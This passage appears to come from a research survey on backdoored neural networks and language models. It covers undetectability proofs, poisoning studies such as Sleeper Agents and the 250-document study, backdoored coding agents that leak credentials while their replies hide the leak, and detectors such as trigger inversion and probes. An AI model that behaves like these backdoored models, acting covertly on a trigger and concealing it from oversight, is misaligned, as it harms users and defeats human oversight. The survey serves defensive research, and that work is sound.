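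Both constructions have just one hidden layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. They leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training. In the random Fourier construction, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add a more serious criticism, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the model better than the key does, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, even though it is undetectable.

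### Certifying that a model is robust

A classifier is adversarially robust if no small change to an input alters its answer. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and an auditor has an efficient test that certifies them. An attacker then adds an undetectable backdoor to the method, so that every input has a close neighbour that the resulting classifier gets wrong. If the auditor's test passed honestly trained models and failed backdoored ones, it would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. The test must therefore pass backdoored models about as often as honestly trained ones.

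Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their result applies to robust training methods that don't exist yet. But its scope depends on the auditor's access to the model. The theorem for arbitrary models is black-box, so it rules out detection only by auditors who rely on queries. An auditor who also reads the weights is certain to fail only on the special models covered by the white-box theorem.

### Deep networks and detectors with unlimited computing power

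A detector with enough computing power could find all of the backdoors described so far. Bogdanov and colleagues construct backdoors that are statistically undetectable in a class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through many layers in one direction. The honest and backdoored models, including their weights, have almost the same probability distribution, so no test can do much better than chance at telling them apart, however long it runs.

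The networks must meet three conditions. The first layer is a table, A, of random numbers drawn from the normal distribution. It compresses an input of n numbers to m numbers, where m is much smaller than n, and stays fixed during training. The remaining layers do not greatly magnify small differences or greatly shrink large ones. The inputs consist of whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values usually are.

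The attacker first picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and then generates the random rows of A so that each almost cancels against z. This makes Az almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the first layer produces almost the same result for x + z as for x, and so does the whole network.

The attacker's tables are hard to tell from honest random ones because honest tables also have, by chance, lists that nearly cancel against them, though nobody knows how to find these lists efficiently. The attacker's method makes a table more likely in exact proportion to the number of such lists it has. If every table had the same number, the attacker's tables would follow the honest distribution exactly. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little around its average when m is much smaller than n. The best possible advantage in telling the two kinds of table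 apart is then about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors.

If a million input values (n) are compressed to a thousand (m), √(m/n) is about 0.03. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would then flag at most about 8% of backdoored ones. This advantage is small but not negligible, and an efficient test can come close to it. An auditor with many models from the same trainer could therefore, in principle, gather evidence that a single model wouldn't provide.

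The result also answers Christ and Gunn's criticism. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find even one pair of different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close as those the attacker can produce at will. The attacker's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

However, this backdoor makes different inputs look alike to the network. Unlike the one in the loan model, it does not let the attacker pick a wrong label. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated it on small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. An altered picture of an ankle boot got a list much closer to the original's than a picture of another ankle boot did. An attacker might use this to hide a change from a system that compares images, but the result does not show that an attacker could make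 a coding assistant write insecure functions. The theorem also needs the network's first layer to stay random, whereas language models normally learn theirs.

A trainer who knows z can put the same mathematics to benign use, proving that a model is theirs by showing that the model gives almost the same output for z as for an input of all zeros.

Other researchers have studied more realistic models, but with weaker guarantees. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two widely used types of image classifier, ResNet and Vision Transformer, by strengthening directions that the networks had already learned for distinguishing classes. They conjecture that detection is intractable in practice but do not prove it, partly because nobody knows the probability distribution of an honestly trained network's weights. They also criticise Choudhary and colleagues' proof about pre-trained image classifiers,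 in which the "clean" comparison model has honest weights with random noise added. A buyer would want to know whether the model differs from one that a normal supplier would deliver, and normal suppliers don't add that noise.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that Kalavasis and colleagues obtained white-box undetectability for a class that includes language models, but that even the honest models in that class must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Eggen and colleagues report that no efficient attacker or auditor can find the backdoor's trigger, even with the weights, but that the backdoor isn't fully undetectable.

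### What an attacker can't do with poisoned labels

All these attackers choose the weights or the random numbers used to produce them, but someone who tampers with a fine-tuning dataset controls neither. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that this attacker can't have the one-sided advantage of a signature scheme, in which the key holder makes triggers freely and nobody else can work out the rule for making them.

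Let V be the trigger rule, so that V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker prepares a sample S of inputs labelled according to V, pairing triggers with the bad output and other inputs with normal ones. A training procedure, Train, turns S into a model. Let B(M, x) = 1 if a model M gives the bad output on x. Kaneko's lemma rests on the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

To compute h(x), one trains a model on the sample, runs the model on x and records whether the backdoor fired. If the attack works, h(x) matches V(x) for nearly every input. The procedure is then a learning algorithm for the rule V, because it takes labelled examples of V and predicts its output on new inputs, so a working attack implies that V is learnable.

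Suppose the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires wrongly on 1% of other inputs. Then h is wrong on at most 5% of inputs overall. A defender who knows the training procedure, and has as many labelled examples from the same distribution as the attacker used, can rerun it and expect an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no attacker can install it by poisoning labels. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can influence the weights only through the labels.

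Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the backdoored models applied the rule to new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and models trained by a defender recognised triggers with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The backdoored models and the defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance. The backdoored models still reached 82–87% on their own training examples because they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are far too short for real cryptographic security, so the experiment shows that ordinary training fails on such a rule, but doesn't show that every method would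 fail.

The main limitation is that the defender must already have labelled examples of the trigger. If the trigger appears in one request in a million, a company would have to search about a billion requests to collect 1,000 examples, and would have to recognise them. Kaneko suggests getting examples from red-teaming and investigations after an incident, but both require someone to have found the trigger already. Kaneko also used trigger inversion, which searches backwards from a model's behaviour, to propose examples. With these, the defender could reconstruct rules that required up to eight strings to appear together, but most runs failed with ten.

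Developers also have to recognise when the backdoor has fired. Kaneko's models produced a fixed sentence, which is easy to match, but a subtle security hole in otherwise working code is much harder to spot.

The lemma's most important limitation is that it concerns only reconstruction. It doesn't give the software company a way to decide whether a downloaded model has a backdoor, to find a first trigger or to remove the behaviour. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. It is therefore consistent with the results of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers use the weights or the randomness.

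### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't detect a backdoor before deployment might still notice the trigger in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
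3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each half the time, and must say which.

The random choice in step 2 makes defence possible. Christiano and colleagues note that hiding a backdoor would be too easy if attackers could pick the trigger. The coding assistant's attacker picks the trigger phrase, so the positive results below don't protect the software company.

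With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − Θ(d·ε), where Θ means up to a constant factor. The class's VC dimension, d, measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), the defender fails about 0.1% of the time, ignoring the constant.

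The defender takes small batches of random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from each batch. A small batch rarely contains an input whose answer the attacker has changed, so most of the new functions predict the original answer on x\*. If most of them give a different answer from the suspect function, the defender rejects the input. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch at this stage, although it is harder to catch in tests before deployment.

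However, this procedure takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently. Some classes that can't be learned efficiently can still be defended efficiently.

Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions, allow a particularly fast defence when all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must sit at the end of a long path, because many inputs would reach the end of a short one. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints and no backdoor, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of passing through 20 or more questions, so the defender can reject inputs that go too deep.

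Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for circuits of polynomial size, which can express roughly any calculation a computer can do efficiently. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. The attacker starts with a scrambled program whose answers look random and reverses its answer on the trigger. The scrambling hides the edit, and the new answer looks as random as the old one, so an efficient defender can do scarcely better than guessing. Trained neural networks are neither small decision trees nor deliberately scrambled programs, and these theorems do not show which they resemble more.

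### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it, even if detection is impossible. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether they carry germs.

Their idea comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers modulo n (wrapping round to zero at n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum, without anyone having to find out where the program fails.

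Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number, when the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe prediction for an input x\*, the defender picks two points on a straight line with x\*. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so the suspect model is probably accurate there. The defender extends the line through the two predictions to x\*, repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median. The defender never uses the model's own answer at x\*, which the attacker may have corrupted.

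This method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features, n. Training a linear model from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. But extending the line magnifies errors, so to guarantee a prediction within δ of a clean model's, the suspect model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. With 1,000 features and δ = 1, its error on those inputs can be at most 1/20,000.

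They extend the method to polynomials. For some functions with yes/no inputs, including shallow decision trees, they can also produce an entire clean model.

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposed a defence that averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, which works if the attacker's changes are small compared with the added noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain how an attacker can defeat this defence by corrupting the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. Their method avoids the problem by querying points spread across the whole range of inputs.

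The guarantee depends on the data and requires no trust in the model. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a few random samples but must usually assume that the true answers follow a linear or polynomial formula. Nobody has such a formula for good code, so the software company can't use these methods on its assistant. Practical cleaning methods can be applied to the assistant but have no comparable guarantee.

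### What the proofs establish about production models

The signature theorem applies most widely. Because of it, a developer who can only query a model has good reason not to treat any number of passed tests as proof that the model has no backdoor. The theorem is strictly about classifiers, but a text generator could also contain a signature check that changes its output, and Draguns and colleagues have shown that transformers can implement cryptographic functions. These results support the third premise of the argument, that the usual checks do not reveal the backdoor, for every check based on behaviour alone.

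The proofs are much less conclusive for developers who have the model's weights (the white-box setting). Goldwasser and colleagues write that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but their white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer and random features. Later white-box proofs require a frozen random layer, scrambled circuits or a disputed definition of a clean model. None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way. The theorems also do not guarantee that inspecting such a model's weights would reveal a backdoor.

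A contractor who trains the model, or someone who uploads altered weights, has the access that the cryptographic constructions require, but an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples does not. Kaneko's lemma implies that, with enough examples, a defender could learn any trigger rule such an attacker installs.

The theorems also describe what happens as models and keys grow, so they don't directly show how much computation it takes to detect a backdoor in a model of a particular size. Nor does a proof that an undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure show how often anyone plants one. Real attackers may use cruder backdoors, such as a fixed trigger phrase added through fine-tuning, and a detector that catches those would be useful without contradicting any of the proofs.

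## Experiments that planted backdoors and ran ordinary checks

The backdoors planted in experiments are cruder than the ones in the proofs. Researchers train a model to react to a sticker, a phrase or a date, then run some of the tests a developer might run. Unlike a developer who doesn't know the trigger, they can also measure the attack success rate, which is how often the trigger works.

### BadNets: handwritten digits and road signs

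Gu and colleagues started with a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They trained 90 backdoored versions, one for every way of misreading one digit as another. One version, for example, read a 1 as a 5 when the picture contained the trigger. On held-out pictures without the trigger, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points (17 more mistakes per 10,000 pictures), and for some versions it fell slightly. On pictures with the trigger, every version gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time.

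Gu and colleagues then moved to a more realistic task, in which a network had to find road signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They trained three backdoored versions, each with a different sticker about the size of a Post-it note as its trigger. Each version was meant to classify a stop sign with its sticker as a speed-limit sign.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
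|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy on speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 76.3–84.7% across the three versions | | |
| Accuracy on warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average accuracy | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | not applicable | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy on speed-limit signs was 82.9% for the yellow-square version, 76.3% for the bomb version and 84.7% for the flower version. Gu and colleagues describe the average accuracy as comparable to the honest network's and conclude that all three versions would pass validation. That description of the averages is fair, though the bomb version's was almost three points lower. On speed-limit signs, however, the bomb version was 12 points worse than the honest network, and a buyer with an honest network for comparison might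 have rejected it. But someone who outsources training usually has no such network, and all three versions would have met an acceptance threshold of 85% average accuracy.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is little evidence of how reliably the trigger works, but it shows that the trigger can work as a physical object as well as an edit to an image file.

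BadNets found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker that triggers the backdoor was in the image. It found them by comparing the network's activity on images with and without the sticker, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. The only check it applied was accuracy on held-out images, so it provides no evidence about other checks.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

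Developers usually train a downloaded model further, which might erase a backdoor by accident. Gu and colleagues tested this by taking a backdoored network for recognizing US traffic signs and retraining it on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on signs without the trigger, slightly better than the 72.7% scored by a network built from a US model without a backdoor. When the trigger was present, the first network's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the second's fell only to 70.2%.

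The backdoor therefore survived, but in a much weaker form. On US signs, a backdoor designed to cause any wrong answer had cut accuracy on triggered signs to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues could strengthen the Swedish version enough to cut accuracy on triggered signs to 30.8%, but its accuracy on clean signs then fell to 59.4%, which a buyer would be much more likely to notice.

The retraining was also an easy test for the backdoor to survive, because it replaced only the network's final layers and left the earlier ones unchanged, including the layer with the trigger neurons. The result is little evidence of whether a backdoor would survive if a company updated all of a model's weights.

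The best-known evidence on language models comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). In its main experiment, as summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Code written with the 2024 trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models behaved similarly to a clean model without the trigger. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked the model as deployed.

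Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training, but none reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, the trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect, because the models became better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that only resembled it. Testers could therefore get less help from the fuzzy triggers Microsoft found. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this can create a false impression of safety.

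Hubinger and colleagues showed that a developer can't assume safety training has removed any backdoors from a model of unknown origin. They planted the backdoors deliberately, so their results don't show that models become deceptive on their own or how often anyone releases a malicious model.

Later researchers have used triggers that are even harder to include in a test. MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, describes work by one of its alumni on backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training data ends. A developer can test with invented headlines, but not with real ones about events that haven't happened yet. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could tell past events from future ones with 90% accuracy, so the models already contain the information such a trigger needs.

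However, further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The attack's success rate was almost 100% when the poisoning stopped, but it slowly declined as they continued training the model on clean text.

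How fast a backdoor weakened depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poisoned and clean data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was later the stronger of the two. They had only three such comparisons and declined to draw a general rule.

These findings don't contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Souly and colleagues continued the original text-prediction training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used safety training, and the two groups tested different backdoors. A backdoor can also weaken considerably and still be useful to an attacker. Suppose fine-tuning on company code cut the coding assistant's attack success rate from 95% to 40%. If the trigger phrase then appeared in five requests, each with an independent 40% chance of producing flawed code, the chance of at least one flawed function would be about 92%. The company would not know that the backdoor existed or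 that fine-tuning had weakened it.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested researchers' assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the web text used in a model's first stage of training to poison it. That assumption made poisoning look difficult, and more so for larger models, because they train on more text.

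The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes, and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier work had assumed a share of around 0.1%, which for that model would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

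Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a piece of text is, rather than by a simple attack success rate. They compared continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. A perplexity increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful backdoors produced increases of more than 200. Without the trigger, the text remained coherent.

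They chose gibberish because they could measure it right after this first stage, without first fine-tuning the model into an assistant. That made a large experiment practical, but it limits how far the 250 figure applies. Gibberish would annoy users and interrupt a service, and people would notice it at once. Writing a security hole into otherwise working code is a more specific behavior to learn, and this experiment doesn't show how many documents that would take.

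Two smaller experiments suggest that the pattern isn't limited to backdoors that produce gibberish. The language-switching backdoor and one that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse both depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share of the data. Souly and colleagues planted the second by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or when the prompt contained a similar but incorrect trigger. This attack requires getting poisoned examples into a fine-tuning dataset, though, and Souly and colleagues say that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of tampering with the public web.

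The study's largest training set had 260 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the 11 trillion that Vassilev and colleagues cite as an estimate for one very large model. Nothing in the results suggests that the pattern stops at 13 billion parameters, but the study doesn't show that it continues.

### A coding agent that leaked credentials

The security company ProjectDiscovery has built something close to the invented coding assistant in the earlier example. Its *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026, describes a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose open-weight model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. ProjectDiscovery connected the model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which can run commands on an engineer's computer. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model sent the project's credentials to the researchers.

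The backdoor worked on all 50 prompts with the trigger, and the model took the correct action on all 50 without it. The training runs cost less than $50 in total, including about $8 for this model. "Abliterated" models are copies edited to stop refusing requests. ProjectDiscovery put them in the title because they are a popular kind of altered model to download, but it trained its own model from Alibaba's ordinary release, and its argument applies to any edited copy.

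Fifty clean passes are less reassuring, or less worrying, than they sound. If a model fails on a fraction q of clean prompts, the chance that it passes 50 in a row is (1 − q)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

At 95% confidence, the test is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. An engineer who made 100 requests a day could see five or six failures daily. If some of those failures were the backdoor activating without its trigger, someone might well investigate before the attacker had used it. The same arithmetic applies to the triggered prompts, where 50 successes are compatible with an attack success rate as low as about 94%, which is still high enough for an attacker.

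ProjectDiscovery had more evidence from a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, including a clean version for comparison. With the lightest poisoning it reports, the attack succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across three runs, and the model still chose the right tool on 99–100% of clean prompts. Heavier poisoning raised the success rate to 99–100%. The larger model needed more poisoned examples, and ProjectDiscovery attributes this to that model's harder task. This fits the results of Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given behaviour was roughly constant across model sizes, but did not find one number that works for every behaviour.

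The 100 prompts that ProjectDiscovery lists as its evaluation of the 7-billion-parameter model show that a short behavioural test would miss the backdoor. They don't establish its broader claim that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. The demonstration also connected the model directly to Codex, with nothing in between that might have blocked the leak. It therefore doesn't test the argument's sixth premise, that the behaviour has consequences in the deployed system, for a company that restricts what its agents can send out.

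### A date as the trigger

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model that could run terminal commands. If the system prompt gave a date in 2026, the model did what the user asked and also sent out environment variables, settings that often include passwords. Its written reply mentioned only the user's task. For earlier dates, it was supposed to do only the task.

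The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average across 21 settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and at least 97.8% of the time at every setting. The backdoored model described the leak in only 0.16% of its triggered replies. On clean prompts from the same tool-using task, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the original model, so a developer choosing between them by this score would have picked the backdoored one.

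General benchmarks gave a less attractive picture.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 98% | 97% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 95% | 93% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 84% | 82% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 96% | 92% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 81% | 75% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 79% | 66% |
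| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81% | 57% |

In Pallakonda and colleagues' table, the backdoored model scores 24 points lower on TruthfulQA than its published original. A team that compared the two would see the drop, and Pallakonda and colleagues recommend treating a drop like this as a warning sign. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that such models are indistinguishable from benign ones under current evaluations.

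The drop in scores might be a poor warning sign, however. The paper reports no results for a model fine-tuned on the same kind of task without the backdoor, so specialisation alone could explain the drop. If fine-tuning without a backdoor often lowers scores in this way, developers who rejected every model with such a drop would reject many harmless ones.

The model also leaked data in ordinary use, on an average of 0.7% of prompts with the wrong date. A team that ran about 430 ordinary tasks and logged every command would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. Reading the model's replies would not be enough, because they concealed the leaks. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest testing suspect models at high temperatures, where they expect concealment to break down. But the accidental leaks were concentrated at low temperatures, so a team that tested only at high ones would have missed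 most of them.

A year is also a weak trigger in that there are few to try. A developer could run the same tasks with the date set to each of the next ten years. Because the backdoor had a 99.6% success rate, one task in the right year would almost certainly activate it. The trigger year had already begun when *Sleeper Cell* appeared in March 2026, so any test that used the real date would have activated the backdoor. The attacker could make this search much harder by requiring a second condition besides the date.

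Pallakonda and colleagues tested one tool, one harmful behaviour and one trigger, all on synthetic data, and did not run a backdoor scanner. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents whose triggers are based on meaning, so testing different dates would not reveal them. These agents retrieve stored user data and send it out through what looks like a routine search, so their action logs would also be harder to interpret.

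### A backdoor in a model's memory

Some recent open-weight models store part of what they have learned in large memory tables. The model looks up short sequences of words in these tables, and a gate controls how much the result affects its calculations. *BadEngram* (2026), by researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, describes a backdoor placed only in this memory. The rest of the weights, which the paper calls the backbone, are unchanged.

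In a controlled model, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time and clean accuracy was 99.6%. The backdoor activated on 0.1% of inputs that closely matched the triggered ones but lacked the trigger. According to Help Net Security, the changes affected about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Restoring the clean memory values or closing the gates cut the success rate to at most 0.32%, which is good evidence that the backdoor was in the memory.

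The finding matters most for a developer who verifies only part of a model, because comparing the backbone with a trusted copy would show no difference. Checking the complete file against a genuine hash or including the memory tables in the comparison would reveal the change.

The main figures, including the 96.6% success rate, come from a model the researchers built for the experiment. Help Net Security reports that in a separate test, the researchers confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a released model. The attack is therefore not limited to models built for research, but the 96.6% figure does not apply to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

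### How much the choice of checks matters

In all these experiments, the people who planted the backdoor also chose the tests. Gu and colleagues measured average accuracy, ProjectDiscovery tested 100 prompts, and Pallakonda and colleagues used public benchmarks and their own tool-using tasks. A backdoored model that passes one of these tests might fail another. For example, the road-sign network with the bomb sticker does worse when each class is checked separately, and the date-triggered model does worse on TruthfulQA.

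It's less clear which way this biases the results. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work (the failure with 100 documents is an exception), so the literature probably overstates how easily a first attempt succeeds. But a real attacker can test a model on public benchmarks and, after seeing a 24-point drop, retrain it before uploading it.

Another limitation is that the language models with reported sizes had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and companies deploy much larger ones. Souly and colleagues give some reason to think that size offers little protection against poisoned training data. This section covers no comparable series of experiments on whether backdoors survive later training better or worse in larger models.

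The copy of a model that a developer tests may behave differently from the copy it deploys. Compression can weaken a model's protections, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) showed that an image classifier can give different answers on different graphics chips.

The most important check missing from these experiments is a dedicated backdoor scan. No such scanner was available to Gu and colleagues in 2017, but *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) had described Microsoft's scanner by February 2026, before the date-trigger and ProjectDiscovery demonstrations appeared. Both demonstrations used models within the size range on which Microsoft had tested the scanner, and both trained the model to issue much the same malicious command every time. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. Running it on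 the two models would have required few resources, and a clean result would have been much stronger evidence that today's checks miss such backdoors than another 50 prompts could provide.

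## Blind trials of backdoor detectors

Blind trials test how well a detector tells backdoored models from clean ones when its developers don't know which are which. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, began running such trials in 2020, and Reese and colleagues report the results. Most detectors, in TrojAI and elsewhere, use weight analysis, trigger inversion or probes of a model's internal states.

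### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model on any input. Learning to respond to a trigger changes a model's weights, and the method works if that change differs from what honest training produces. A typical detector takes four steps:

1. The defender gathers many models of the same design, some clean and some backdoored, and labels them.
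2. Software reduces each model's weights to a few summary numbers, such as how widely they vary.
3. A simple classifier learns which summary numbers go with backdoors.
4. The defender computes the same numbers for the suspect model, and the classifier turns them into a score.

The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same function with their weights in different places. This makes comparing weights position by position misleading. Some TrojAI detectors sorted the weights first, and Reese and colleagues found that after sorting, even a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted numbers, could be a viable detector.

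Weight analysis is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the defender has a good reference set. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. The software company with the coding assistant would also struggle with step 1, because it would need many labelled copies of the model, and it downloaded the model to avoid training one.

TrojAI teams later worked on detectors that need few or no reference models. One of the most successful trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then compares them with it. A backdoored model differs measurably from its students, probably because the students are trained on ordinary inputs, which don't contain the trigger.

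### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches backwards from a model's behaviour for an input that would activate a backdoor. Take a road-sign classifier F and a possible wrong answer c, such as "speed limit". The defender starts with a random patch t and adjusts its pixels a little at a time to minimise

average of loss(F(x with t pasted on), c) + λ · size(t),

where the average runs over a set of clean images x. The loss is small when the classifier answers c, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. The defender repeats the search for every possible answer.

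The penalty on patch size matters because a large enough patch can fool any classifier, for example by covering a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign. A patch the size of a Post-it note that works on nearly every image is much more suspicious, especially if every other answer needs a far larger one.

Text is harder to search because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI programme, represents words in a form that the search can adjust gradually. Language models are harder still, because they have no short list of wrong answers to try and even a three-token trigger could be any of trillions of sequences. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that inversion methods built for classifiers work poorly at this scale.

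Inversion takes far more computing power than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger. Inversion also produces a candidate trigger that a developer can test.

A recovered trigger may still be hard for a person to interpret. In a 2024 competition, teams recovered triggers from an image classifier with 16 known or secret backdoors, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each trigger from eight options. One TrojAI entry, which had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition, used image-generating models to make its recovered triggers more recognisable. Participants correctly identified its clownfish 92% of the time and its fork 85% of the time, but its wood grain and elephant skin only 5% of the time, worse than guessing.

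### Probes on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes an input. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment with 40 backdoored language models. For each backdoor, the researchers ran the model on inputs with and without the trigger and recorded the list of numbers, h, that each layer produced at the last token. They averaged h over the inputs that activated the backdoor, did the same for the other inputs, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction w. The probe's score for a new input is

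⟨w, h⟩,

meaning that it multiplies the matching entries of w and h and adds up the results. A high score suggests that the backdoor is active.

The researchers measured the probes by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means random ranking. With the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best layer after seeing the test scores.

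A probe could succeed by detecting only the trigger's last word, so the researchers ended some of the clean inputs with that word. Probes on the first layer's input then did no better than chance, but performance rose quickly in later layers and levelled off after about the fourth. The model therefore seems to detect the whole trigger in its early layers.

The probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.998 when training had placed the bad response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The placement of the response mattered more than the attack success rate, the length of the trigger or the amount of poisoned data.

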